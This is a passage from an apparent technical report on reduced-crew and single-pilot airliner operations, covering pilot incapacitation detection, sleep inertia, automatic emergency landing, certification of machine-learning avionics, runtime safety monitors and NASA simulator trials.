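| Method | Average delay | Most likely to miss |
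|---|---|---|
| Colleague in the next seat | 90 seconds | A pilot who seems normal or denies that anything is wrong |
| Camera | Seconds to minutes, depending on its setting | Illness or confusion with the eyes open |
| Prompt every 10 minutes, with 30 seconds to answer | 5.5 minutes | A confused pilot who still presses the button |
| Check for illogical inputs | Seconds, if there is an input | A pilot who does nothing |
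| Cabin visit every 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | Subtle incapacitation |

A camera combined with occasional prompts would cover more cases than either alone, but neither would replace a colleague who can ask a pale or silent pilot what is wrong.

### How reliable detection must be

Roelen and colleagues class a failure to detect incapacitation as a major failure condition, which may occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. They estimate that sudden, complete incapacitation happens at most about once in a million flight hours among pilots aged 55 to 64. If the limit applies to undetected incapacitations, an aircraft with no detector would meet it for incapacitations of this kind.

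The lenient classification is defensible for eMCO only if the automation can handle whatever happens until the resting pilot wakes at the scheduled time. SiPO has no second pilot on board, so an undetected collapse would probably be catastrophic.

The limit is much harder to meet for subtle incapacitation. In the survey by Roelen and colleagues, pilots noticed it in a colleague about once every 435 flight hours. A detector would have to catch about 99.6% of such episodes to miss only one per 100,000 flight hours.

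### A thousand false alarms for one real one

Suppose a detector never misses a collapse and gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours. In a million hours it will produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real alarm, so an alarm has a 0.1% chance of being real. The ratio is worse for pilots aged 25 to 44. Roelen and colleagues put their risk at no more than about six collapses in 100 million hours, which would mean almost 17,000 false alarms for each real one.

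An airline with 100 aircraft that each fly 4,500 hours a year, half of that time with one pilot at the controls, would have about 225 false alarms a year and a real collapse every four or five years. Each false alarm would wake a pilot who needed the rest. Crews would soon assume that any alarm was false, and a resting pilot may then take longer to get up.

A confirming prompt would help a great deal. When the detector registers a possible problem, it first prompts the lone pilot to respond and wakes the other pilot only if there is no answer. The table is based on the assumption that a collapsed pilot never answers.

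| Arrangement | False wake-ups per million hours | Chance that a wake-up is for a real collapse |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Healthy pilots answer 99% of prompts | 10 | 9% |
| Healthy pilots answer 99.9% of prompts | 1 | 50% |

The prompt takes perhaps 30 seconds, which is acceptable in cruise but not during a landing. A confused pilot may also press the button and cancel a correct alarm. A safer design would wake the other pilot anyway if the detector raised the alarm again within a few minutes.

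A larger share of the detector's alarms would be correct if it also caught sleepiness. Fatigue was the most common impairment in the survey, mentioned in 39% of usable answers, and many pilots said they had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. If a detector caught every episode of the kind that pilots notice once in 435 hours, it would give about 2,300 correct alarms per million hours alongside its 1,000 false ones. About 70% of its alarms would then be correct, so crews would have more reason to trust it. Designers should therefore aim first at drowsiness, which is common and which cameras can at least partly measure.

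### Keeping the aircraft safe in the meantime

Until a fit pilot takes over, the autopilot must keep working even after a system failure. Some events also require action within seconds or minutes, so Roelen and colleagues list responses that an eMCO aircraft must be able to carry out by itself:

- descend if the cabin loses pressure;
- follow the collision-avoidance system's instructions if another aircraft comes too close;
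- shut down a burning engine and put out the fire, or tackle a fire in the cargo hold or electronics bay.

Airbus, Dassault and Garmin already have automatic emergency descent systems, and Airbus has automatic collision avoidance. An engine fire is harder to automate because shutting down the wrong engine may be impossible to undo. If an engine fails in cruise over mountains such as the Himalayas while the pilot is unconscious, the aircraft may descend towards the terrain. It would need automatic terrain avoidance, which fighter jets have, or the airline could forbid solo segments on such routes.

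Someone must also keep the sick pilot away from the controls. The returning pilot may need the cabin crew's help with this and with first aid. Roelen and colleagues warn of a "leadership vacuum" if the cabin crew look to a pilot who has just woken up and is not yet ready to give orders. They recommend that pilots and cabin crew discuss this before the flight.

### Waking the other pilot

Current crew-rest areas have a horn and a telephone handset, but an unconscious pilot can't use them. The detector would have to sound the alarm and perhaps announce the reason. A pilot who has just woken may not take in the announcement because of sleep inertia, a period of impaired thinking after waking.

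Of the pilots who answered the survey question, 76% had experienced sleep inertia in flight. They said it lasted 17 minutes on average, and described thinking slowly and feeling physically awake before they were mentally awake. The aerospace centres advise planning for up to 35 minutes of sleep inertia, well over the 20 minutes that pilots get to recover after controlled rest. They base this advice on earlier research, although crews in their own simulator trials showed no effect on performance.

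The impairment after waking seems to fade exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. If 5% of it remained after 35 minutes, about half would be left after eight minutes and 18% after 20 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, because people differ and the effect depends on how they slept.

Pilots in the trials had difficulty following a rule that kept them away from the controls for a fixed time after waking. Several called the fixed recovery time artificial and thought it unrealistic for a captain to stand by during an emergency. The rule makes even less sense when the other pilot is unconscious. Pilots also misjudge their own sleep inertia and may think they are fit too soon. The aerospace centres therefore want guidelines on which information and decisions a pilot can safely handle straight after waking. For example, the pilot might first check that the autopilot is holding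 height and speed, and wait to choose a diversion airport if the fault allows it.

A panic attack in the lone pilot could be especially confusing for the pilot who returns to help. If a system failure triggers the attack, the same failure may automatically wake the other pilot, who would see the failure but might not realise that the first pilot is incapacitated.

The worst case for a sleeper is a sudden loss of cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time, and the aerospace centres are not sure that this is feasible. Pilots could sleep with their masks on, but many would sleep badly. If neither pilot gets a mask on in time, the flight's safety depends on the aircraft descending by itself to between 10,000 and 14,000 feet. An applicant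 should assume that the sleeper will not get a mask on in time, and treat the automatic descent as the main protection.

### Toilet breaks

On an ordinary flight, a pilot who needs the toilet leaves the other at the controls, but in an eMCO segment the other pilot is asleep. Van Drongelen, Karwal and Simons (2024) used the same pilot survey to examine this problem for EASA in *Report on solutions in relation to breaks due to physiological needs*. Pilots reported an average of 2 hours and 9 minutes between toilet breaks, with a median of 2 hours. A solo segment is expected to last about that long or somewhat longer.

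These intervals reflect habit, and pilots could wait longer. Most healthy pilots could get through a segment by using the lavatory beforehand, but coffee, an upset stomach, an infection or unexpected menstrual bleeding can make a visit urgent. Waiting also has risks, since experiments have linked a strong urge to urinate with poorer attention and working memory.

The two manufacturers that gave the researchers information had different solutions. One would put a toilet inside the cockpit, from which the pilot could neither see the instruments nor talk to controllers. A typical visit would leave the flight deck unattended for 5 to 10 minutes, and sometimes it would be unattended for 20. The autopilot would fly, as it did on the Lufthansa flight, but the pilot would be conscious and close enough to respond to an alarm.

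The other manufacturer would never let the lone pilot leave the seat without first waking the colleague and waiting for the sleep inertia to pass. A pilot who couldn't wait that long would count as incapacitated. Van Drongelen and colleagues also considered nappies, urine bottles and special diets, which military pilots and astronauts have used, but rejected them for airline pilots as distracting, unhygienic or unacceptable.

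Toilet breaks would interrupt solo flying far more often than seizures would. The airline with 100 aircraft would fly about 90,000 solo segments a year if each lasted two and a half hours. If one in 100 ended early for a toilet break, groggy pilots would have to take control about 900 times a year. An applicant should therefore treat these breaks as part of normal operations and include them in the risk calculation.

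### Emergency automatic landing

Many airliners can already land themselves in fog, but the pilots have to choose the airport, set up the approach and lower the flaps and landing gear. An emergency system has to do all of this alone. Garmin's Autoland starts when someone aboard presses a button, or by itself when the pilot has stopped interacting with the aircraft. It then works through the following steps:

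1. It chooses an airport, taking into account fuel, weather, terrain and the length of the runway.
2. It broadcasts the emergency and its intentions by radio, and shows the passengers what is happening.
3. It flies the approach with satellite guidance, lands, brakes and stops the engine.

A pilot who recovers can switch the system off. It cannot negotiate with controllers, who have to clear other traffic out of its way. Because it relies on satellite navigation, jamming or false signals could also be a serious problem.

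The FAA first certified Autoland in 2020, on the single-engine Piper M600. Approvals for the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet followed that year, and owners of some Beechcraft King Airs can now have it installed. No airliner has a certified equivalent. Airbus tested an automatic emergency diversion on an A350 in its DragonFly research project, which it presented in 2023.

The first known use of Autoland in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A King Air 200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland activated and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. According to the radio message, a pilot was incapacitated, but the operator said both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. They decided to leave the system on because of the difficult conditions.

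The landing shows that the system can work outside a test programme, but not that it can recognise incapacitation, since according to the operator neither pilot was incapacitated. One success is also compatible with almost any failure rate, whereas SiPO would need about 999 successes in 1,000. An airliner also needs a much longer runway and may be three hours from one.

### Taking over from the ground

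A remote pilot could make decisions that an automatic system cannot, such as agreeing on a new route with controllers. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on the European Union's research website CORDIS, describes how the SAFELAND project would arrange this for single-pilot operations. In cruise, one ground operator would support several flights. If a pilot collapsed, that operator would pass the flight to a standby colleague, who would take control and become its pilot-in-command. During departure and arrival, each flight would have its own operator, who could take over directly.

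Near the ground, even a dedicated operator may take over too late. An airliner on final approach descends at about 700 feet per minute, so it covers the last 500 feet in about 43 seconds. A colleague takes 90 seconds on average to detect a pilot's incapacitation, which would be too long even if the operator could then take control instantly. In its SiPO report for EASA, the Dutch aerospace centre therefore calls for almost instantaneous detection, and for aircraft that can complete or abandon a take-off or landing on their own. Such aircraft would need a remote pilot mainly to make judgements rather than to fly.

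The other weakness is the data link. If it fails, the remote pilot can't help, so the aircraft must still be able to land by itself. An attacker who gained control of the link could use the system to endanger passengers. European research continues in the RESPONSE project, which is studying autonomous help for a single pilot who becomes incapacitated, according to CORDIS.

### A pilot who means harm

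In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. None of the detectors above would have helped, because the co-pilot was awake and could have answered every prompt.

Three days later, EASA recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, usually by having a flight attendant step in when a pilot left. Some airlines objected that this created greater security risks than it removed. In 2016, EASA withdrew the recommendation and advised each airline to assess the risk itself, although it saw no sign that the two-person rule had done more harm than good. Lufthansa once had such a rule but dropped it after deciding that it did not improve safety.

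CIAIAC disagreed after the 2024 seizure. A second person could have noticed the co-pilot's condition, raised the alarm and opened the door, so CIAIAC recommended that operators reassess the risk. EASA cites the case in a revised safety bulletin, *SIB No.: 2016-09R1*, and acknowledges that time alone in the cockpit can lead to long periods of unmonitored flight. The bulletin's recommendations are not mandatory.

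On an eMCO flight, a two-person rule would keep a flight attendant in the cockpit for over two hours at a time. The attendant would notice sooner if the pilot collapsed, but would be away from the cabin and, as an untrained observer, could do little to stop a pilot who was determined to crash.

Medical screening offers limited protection. Roelen and colleagues estimate that examiners miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. Most people with such problems are not dangerous, so better detection alone would not identify the rare pilot who is.

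A lone pilot already has an opportunity to do harm whenever the other pilot goes to the toilet, and the Germanwings descent took only about ten minutes. eMCO would make that opportunity longer and more predictable, and the only person who could intervene would be asleep. To reduce this added risk, an alarm that the lone pilot cannot silence could wake the resting pilot whenever the aircraft unexpectedly leaves its cleared altitude. The rest area could also be inside the locked part of the aircraft, so that the lone pilot could not lock the resting pilot out.

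Neither measure guarantees that the second pilot would regain control in time. Letting the automation or a ground operator overrule the lone pilot would give stronger protection, but a fault or a cyberattack could then take control away from a healthy pilot. EASA has left this problem open, and lists a way to prevent security threats among what a future smart cockpit would need before it could support smaller crews.

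## Assuring automation that cannot hand back control

If the lone pilot on an eMCO flight collapses, the autopilot may have to fly for 40 or 50 minutes before anyone fully alert can take over. A healthy pilot who is busy with an emergency may also need it to keep flying. Manufacturers did not design today's autopilots for this. An autopilot disconnects when its sensors disagree or when conditions go beyond its certified limits, and the pilots then have to fly by hand. Rushby notes in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that the autopilot disconnects without warning, whereas two pilots exchange set phrases ("your airplane", "my airplane") so that both know who is flying.

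### Fail-operational design

A fail-stop system switches itself off when it detects a fault, while a fail-operational system keeps performing its function, usually because it has spare channels. With two computers, a disagreement reveals a fault but not which computer has it, so disconnecting both is the cautious response. With three, the system can follow the majority and keep operating. Some airliners already have fail-operational autopilots for landing in thick fog, where a disconnection just above the runway would be dangerous.

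Voting works only if the healthy computers start from the same data. A faulty connection can deliver different values to different computers, which then disagree although each is working correctly. Data exchanges between the computers prevent this. In related research for the FAA, Alves and colleagues reviewed several aircraft incidents and attributed them largely to designs that lacked safeguards such as these exchanges.

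A single event can also disable every channel at once. The ARIAS study therefore adds a "never give up" requirement that the automation must keep flying even in conditions nobody could certify it for. Alves and colleagues illustrate this with two accidents.

### Air France 447 and United 232

The Airbus A330 of Air France 447 had three airspeed probes, and ice blocked all of them. When the autopilot disconnected, the captain was on a rest break and two co-pilots were at the controls. The captain returned about a minute and a half later, after the aircraft had stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard.

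Pilots who lose their airspeed readings in cruise are supposed to hold pitch and thrust constant. Alves and colleagues suggest that automation could offer to do the same, perhaps slightly better, by using the last good airspeed and the current groundspeed. Even a crude version might have been enough, because the airspeed probes recovered within about a minute.

However, nobody could certify this as safe. At high altitude, the range between the speed at which the wing stalls and the speed at which buffeting begins is narrow, and an aircraft with constant pitch and thrust can drift out of it in turbulence. Ground speed is an imperfect substitute for airspeed because it also depends on the wind.

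United 232, a DC-10, was cruising over Iowa in July 1989 when its tail engine burst. The debris disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. An instructor travelling as a passenger worked the throttles while the three crew members did everything else. They reached Sioux City, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived the crash landing.

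Alves and colleagues propose an adaptive controller for such cases, meaning software that adjusts to how the damaged aircraft responds. The idea is feasible. In 1995, NASA landed an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, with a computer steering it by engine thrust alone, though that aircraft was undamaged. To certify the controller, a manufacturer would have to show that it works after any damage that might disable the hydraulics, and nobody can list all the possibilities.

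### A loophole and a trap

Alves and colleagues want regulators to relax certification requirements for these situations. If the alternative is an almost certain crash, it makes little sense to reject a system because it might fail. They also want air traffic control to treat an aircraft in this mode as if its pilot had declared an emergency, and the automation to try to land as soon as possible instead of continuing to the destination.

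One risk is that relaxed rules become a loophole for difficult cases that still need strong certification. Air France 447 shows how hard it is to decide which cases those are. There is no certifiably safe way to fly without airspeed data, which is an argument for relaxing the rules. But crews of similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in ice before 2009, so the problem was foreseeable. A sensible compromise would be to relax the rules only for what happens after the data is lost. The manufacturer would still have to show that losing all airspeed data is as rare as the normal limits require.

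The other risk is that the mode starts when nothing is seriously wrong. For example, a false report of total hydraulic failure could make the automation stop using control surfaces that still work. Rushby calls this a "trap". Alves and colleagues think an independent monitor could prevent it by checking the aircraft's state before the mode starts.

### How exposure time changes the target

Existing safety assessments often assume that a critical function has to work for only a few minutes, such as during the landing. In a reduced-crew operation, the automation may have to work for the whole flight. If a function is known to work when it is first needed, then for small probabilities:

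highest failure rate per hour = allowed probability per flight / hours of exposure

For a function whose loss would be catastrophic, the limit of one failure per billion flight hours allows one failure in 100 million ten-hour flights.

| When the function must work | Hours of exposure | Highest failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| During a two-minute landing | 1/30 | 3 in 10 million |
| During five hours of solo segments | 5 | 2 in 1 billion |
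| Throughout the flight | 10 | 1 in 1 billion |

The function is exposed 300 times longer over the whole flight than in the landing, so its permitted failure rate per hour is 300 times lower. Adding a spare channel helps, but the spare is also exposed for longer. If the function is lost only when two independent channels both fail, the chance of losing it rises with the square of the exposure, here by a factor of 90,000. Diverting as soon as one channel fails would limit the increase.

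These figures assume that nobody can take over, which in eMCO is true mainly while the lone pilot is incapacitated. If the pilot is incapacitated once in a million hours and the autopilot must then fly alone for 50 minutes, an autopilot that failed at random once in about 800 hours would keep the combined risk to one in a billion per hour. Random failures are therefore manageable. An event that both disables the automation and overloads the pilot is harder to deal with, because the two probabilities are no longer independent.

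Experience can justify tolerating some faults. Alves and colleagues point out that regulators let aircraft fly for a limited time with certain known faults in their electronic engine controls, based on the record of engines in service. But a cockpit-wide system could affect the whole aircraft rather than a single engine, and it has no comparable service record.

### What the present standards check

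Reliable hardware doesn't make a system safe if the software is wrong, so aviation also controls design errors, mainly through three standards. ARP4754 covers the aircraft and its systems. Engineers derive each system's requirements from those of the aircraft and assign an assurance level, from A if a failure could be catastrophic to E if it would not affect safety. DO-178C covers the software, and DO-254 covers the electronic hardware.

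Under DO-178C, the developer has to show that:

- every software requirement follows from a requirement at the level above;
- the code implements those requirements and does nothing else;
- tests cover every requirement and exercise the structure of the code.

At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if the software permits an action only below a certain height and speed, one pair of tests varies only the height and another varies only the speed.

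These checks reveal little about a trained neural network. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a single input can run nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights set during training, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) says that learning breaks the chain from aircraft requirements down to the implementation. DO-254 can still help show that a chip calculates the network's output correctly, but not that the network produces the right output.

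Mistakes can also be hard to foresee. Alves and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing one pixel fooled image-recognition networks on 73.8% of the images attacked, with an average confidence of 98.7%. An analyst listing the ways a component can fail would be unlikely to think of a one-pixel change.

Manufacturers may still want to use machine learning because it can do tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily do. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give the examples of seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. However, Alves and colleagues consider three ways to build an automated crew member, and machine learning is only one of them.

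| Method | What assurance can examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Write explicit rules | Requirements and code, as now | The rules may not cover an unforeseen situation |
| Train on examples | Training data and test results | The system has learned only the kinds of emergency it has seen |
| Plan during flight from a model of the aircraft and its procedures | Whether the model is correct and complete | The search for a plan may take too long |

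Holding pitch and thrust after a loss of airspeed data is simple enough to write as a conventional rule. An applicant can therefore keep machine learning out of some of the functions that cannot hand back control, which would make the safety case easier.

### Why testing alone is not enough

Engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, and Rushby shows that they cannot test it for long enough to make up for this. All the aircraft of one type may fly about a billion hours in total, but a manufacturer can test for perhaps 100,000. A fault that causes a failure once in a million hours has a 90% chance of staying hidden in such a test, yet would cause about 1,000 failures over the life of the type.

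Confidence therefore has to come partly from evidence that the software has no faults. Rushby's formula is:

chance of n hours without failure = P + (1 − P) × (1 − F)ⁿ

P is the probability that the software is free of faults, and F is its chance of failing in any hour if it has faults. Over a very long life, the chance that faulty software never fails shrinks towards zero, so the overall probability of operating without failure approaches P. Engineers normally gain confidence in P by scrutinising requirements, design and code, but they cannot do this with a trained network.

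Even a P of 0.9 would leave one aircraft type in ten with a fault, so Rushby adds evidence from service. If P is above 0.9, he considers the prediction useful as long as at least a tenth of the total hours have already passed without a failure. A new type starts with few aircraft, so flight tests can support a prediction for the first months of service, and those months can then support a prediction for the next ones. The airline with 100 aircraft in the earlier example would fly 225,000 solo hours a year, so it would need about 25,000 failure-free hours before the first full year. That is achievable, but it depends on the regulator being willing to ground the fleet if a failure occurs.

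### The replacement standards in 2026

According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA's proposed AI rule of November 2025 covers supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and unsupervised learning, in which the software finds patterns in unlabelled data. Later work is to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and generative AI.

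According to EASA (2026), the June 2026 concept paper adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. The paper is not binding, and comments on it closed on 12 August. An unofficial summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two ideas in the concept paper that matter for reduced crews. An independent "operational oversight system" could stand in for the human supervisor, and an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The lower level would not be available where a failure could be catastrophic, so it would not help with the functions that SiPO depends on most.

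Industry is writing a more detailed standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, describes a first edition limited to supervised learning that stops before the system enters service. The standard cannot be used above assurance level C, which corresponds to a major failure, and it excludes human factors and security. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the joint committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

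The level C limit is the main obstacle for a reduced-crew applicant. If nobody can take over from the automation, its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, which calls for level B or A. The first edition could cover a network that suggests diversion airports, but not one that flies the aircraft while the pilot is unconscious.

The FAA's roadmap also starts with less critical uses. It separates learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. In July 2024, the FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It gave learning systems a lower priority and expected them to remain a research topic for more than three years. The AHMIIAS copilot, which changes its warnings in response to the pilot's answers, would count as a learning system if it kept learning in service.

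The FAA and the ARIAS researchers also disagree about whether to treat the automation as a copilot. Rushby wants it to be more like a human copilot than a conventional autopilot. The FAA's roadmap says that AI "cannot be a copilot" or part of crew resource management, because such language blurs who is responsible. The roadmap assigns that responsibility to the designer. This correction is useful because a designer can answer for a specified function much more easily than for general good judgement, but the functions that a second pilot performs are still needed.

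Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, as saying that calling a system AI does not justify less control or understanding of it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, concludes that aviation needs new standards specific to AI and recommends further research on monitoring AI systems in real time.

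### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor checks a learned system's behaviour in flight against limits that engineers can state and verify, which makes it less important to understand everything inside the system. Brat, Davies and colleagues (2016) summarised the idea in *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* as "Verify not what system will do, but what system must not do."

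Suppose a learned system lowers the landing gear at 9,000 feet and 260 knots. With the limit that Alves and colleagues suggest, the sequence would be:

1. The monitor reads the height, the speed and the position of the gear.
2. It compares them with the rule that the gear should be up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots.
3. It checks whether an emergency justifies an exception.
4. If not, it raises an alarm, and the automation or the pilot has to correct the problem. Only the pilot can override the alarm, and can also record a disagreement for engineers to study later.
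5. If nobody corrects the problem, a simpler, verified controller takes over from the learned system.

The monitor would raise the same alarm if the pilot had lowered the gear, so it checks both the pilot and the automation, as a second pilot would.

The last step is an addition from the runtime assurance design in Neogi and colleagues' paper on risk mitigation. The fallback needs care even in this simple case. Many airliners have a lower speed limit for raising the landing gear than for flying with it down, so the controller would have to slow the aircraft first, because raising the gear at once could damage it.

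Neogi and colleagues require the monitor to be independent of the system it watches and assured to a higher level. Together, the monitor and the fallback must keep the aircraft within safe limits or return it to them. This arrangement offers a way around the level C limit, because ARP4754 allows a lower level for one of two independent parts if the other meets the full level. A learned system at level C could then work under a conventional monitor and fallback at level A.

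### Monitoring one function or the whole aircraft

Aircraft already have monitors, but each usually covers a single function. A fuel monitor, for instance, compares the fuel system's inputs and outputs with that system's requirements. Alves and colleagues propose a "pervasive" monitor for the whole aircraft.

| | Conventional monitor | Pervasive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | One function | The aircraft, its surroundings and the effects of what pilot and automation do |
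| What it compares this with | The requirements of that function | A model of safe flight, based on flying handbooks and regulations |
| Whether it can catch pilot error | Usually not | Yes, if the error breaks a rule in the model |
| Use with a learned system | Difficult, because the system may have no written requirements | Possible, because the rules concern the aircraft |

The model of safe flight would have a general part for all aircraft and a separate part for each type. Regulators or international bodies could maintain the general part so that each manufacturer would not have to write its own. Checking a flight against the model should be much easier than flying. For example, the monitor only has to judge whether the landing gear's current position is acceptable, not work out the best time to lower it.

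### How good the monitor must be

Alves and colleagues estimate the risk with a formula:

risk per hour ≤ C₁ × A × M + C₂ × W

A is the probability per hour that the aircraft, including its pilot and automation, gets into an unsafe condition. M is the chance that the monitor misses that condition, and C₁ is the cost of a miss. W is the probability per hour of a false alarm, and C₂ is the cost of one.

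Alves and colleagues suggest an M of at most 0.1, though they acknowledge that this figure is a guess. If the target is one undetected catastrophic condition in a billion hours, an M of 0.1 means the pilot and the automation could cause one in 100 million hours. The monitor has to make up only for the safety lost by reducing the crew.

Multiplying A by M would normally be risky, because two programs often fail in the same difficult situations. The researchers avoid this problem by basing M on the probability that the monitor has no faults at all. A faultless monitor catches every violation of its rules, however difficult the situation is for the other system. If we are 90% confident that the monitor is faultless, M is 0.1. Such confidence is realistic only for a simple program with clear requirements.

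For W, they allow about one false alarm per aircraft per year, or roughly one every 10,000 hours. They call the combination demanding because a monitor cautious enough to miss little tends to give more false alarms.

### Experience in flight

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have had a system that works on this principle since 2014. It compares the predicted flight path with a map of the terrain and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. This is good evidence that a monitor can protect an incapacitated pilot when the limit is clear and one manoeuvre nearly always works, but few of the rules for operating an airliner are that simple.

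NASA has built a broader system for flight tests on a small drone. The system, described by Neogi and colleagues, runs on a computer separate from the commercial autopilot and monitors for hazards such as loss of control or leaving the approved airspace. A fixed table then selects one of five responses: return to the launch site, land at the nearest prepared site, land at the nearest unprepared site, come down immediately, or hold position. Their paper describes the design and a way to judge its benefits, but gives no failure rates that an airline applicant could use.

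The drone example also shows that choosing a response becomes difficult when two hazards occur together. Neogi and colleagues warn against simply choosing the action that reduces total risk most, because it may greatly reduce the risk from a lesser hazard while leaving a catastrophic one in place.

### Where monitors fall short

A monitor can enforce only the rules it contains. The landing-gear limit, for example, has a gap at low altitude, and thousands of other rules could have similar gaps. Flying handbooks also rely on readers' judgement. Rushby recalls that expert systems, earlier programs that tried to capture specialists' knowledge as rules, were disappointing. Alves and colleagues expect validating the full model to take significant work, but think it is feasible.

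A correct program can still give the wrong answer if its data are wrong. Alves and colleagues want separate sensors for the automation and the remaining pilot, and their argument for independence applies equally to the monitor. Rushby suggests that the monitor might use the same sensors as the automation but interpret them more simply. That would protect against the automation misreading good data, but not against ice on every airspeed probe.

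The monitor also has to determine what the aircraft is doing. Rushby cites the crash of an Emirates Boeing 777 in Dubai in August 2016. The wheels touched the runway before the crew abandoned the landing, and this contact disabled the switches that would have increased the thrust. The crew did not notice in time that the engines were still idling, and the aircraft sank back onto the runway. A monitor that still classed the flight as a landing might not have flagged the idle thrust.

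False alarms are easier to measure than missed hazards. An airline could run the monitor on ordinary two-pilot flights without connecting it to the controls or displays. Thirty thousand hours without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 hours, and a fleet of 100 aircraft would fly that many in under four weeks. The same trial would reveal few missed hazards because dangerous conditions are rare. To measure those, the applicant would need simulations and past accidents.

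The FAA's roadmap raises the more basic question of why a fallback that can guarantee safety isn't the main system. Often the reason is that the fallback does less. A drone that lands immediately is safe, but it doesn't deliver its parcel. An airliner has fewer such options because it cannot stop in flight, and some failures leave it with none. On Air France 447, a monitor could have detected that the airspeed readings were unreliable, but there was no verified controller to switch to. The fallback would have been to hold pitch and thrust, which nobody could guarantee was safe.

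## Testing the reduced crew in simulators

When neither the automation nor its fallback can cope with a failure, the flight depends on the pilots. An applicant for eMCO therefore needs evidence of how a lone pilot handles failures, and how well a colleague who has just woken up can help. Airlines can't safely collect that evidence on passenger flights, so researchers use full-motion simulators.

### Designing a trial

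The failures should come from the hazard analysis, but a trial has room for only a few, so researchers choose ones that test different abilities. NASA and the FAA tested smaller crews in a Boeing 737 simulator with two failures of each of these kinds:

- failures that set off no alert at first, which test monitoring;
- failures with an alert that leave an autopilot available, which test diagnosis and the use of checklists;
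- failures with an alert that also take away the autopilot, which test how much a pilot can do while flying by hand.

An eMCO trial also needs a problem that worsens gradually, such as a passenger's illness, because the lone pilot then has to decide when to wake the resting pilot.

The best comparison for a lone pilot is a two-pilot crew that faces the same failure in the same aircraft and is equally tired. Without that comparison, researchers can see a lone pilot make a mistake but can't tell whether a normal crew would have avoided it. If the same pilots fly both alone and in pairs, differences in skill cancel out, but the second time they know what will fail. Using different pilots for each condition avoids this problem, but researchers then need many more of them because pilots vary so much.

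| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made and caught | Video and simulator recordings | Someone has to decide what counts as an error |
| Time to act | Time from the alert to each correct step | A fast response can be wrong |
| Workload | Pilots' ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and so on | A pilot who has overlooked a problem may report an easy flight |
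| Eye movements | Cameras that track the eyes | Looking at a display is not the same as understanding it |
| Sleepiness | Ratings at intervals, or electrodes on the skin | The ratings themselves interrupt a boring flight |

Pilots who come to a simulator expect something to break. To reduce this expectation, researchers can conceal the purpose of the trial, include uneventful flights and vary when the failure occurs. The single late surprise suggested earlier for monitoring tests is more realistic, but it yields only one result per day of testing. Researchers should decide beforehand what counts as a failed run, so that they aren't tempted to excuse a bad one afterwards.

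### NASA's comparison of three crews

*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, describes the NASA trial, in which 36 pilots from five airlines, in 18 crews, flew a route from Denver to Albuquerque over two days. For each failure the paper compares six runs with two pilots, six with a first officer whose captain was resting, and six with a single pilot. The resting captain stayed in his seat, cut off from the sights and sounds of the flight, and returned to duty two minutes after the alert.

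One of the failures was a hydraulic leak. Another was a broken generator drive shaft, which Kramer, Etherington and colleagues analyse in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*. The drive shaft failure is harder to diagnose because the loss of electrical power makes other systems fail one after another. The right checklist has the crew disconnect the damaged drive, which could otherwise cause an engine fire.

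| Result in six runs of each kind | Two pilots | Captain resting at first | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic leak: average time to start the right checklist | 0.9 minutes | About 3 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Hydraulic leak: pilot lost track of the altitude | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Drive shaft: crew chose the right checklist first | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive shaft: crew ran the right checklist before landing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
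| Drive shaft: cabin lost pressure | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Chance alone was unlikely to produce such a large difference in when crews started the hydraulic checklist. However, five of the six first officers with a resting captain waited for him before starting it, so the two-minute rule explains most of their delay.

Both pilots who lost track of their altitude were flying alone. One selected the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other was busy with the checklist and let the aircraft descend 12,000 feet over nearly ten minutes before he switched on the remaining autopilot. Controllers had cleared him to descend, but he had not expected the aircraft to start descending by itself.

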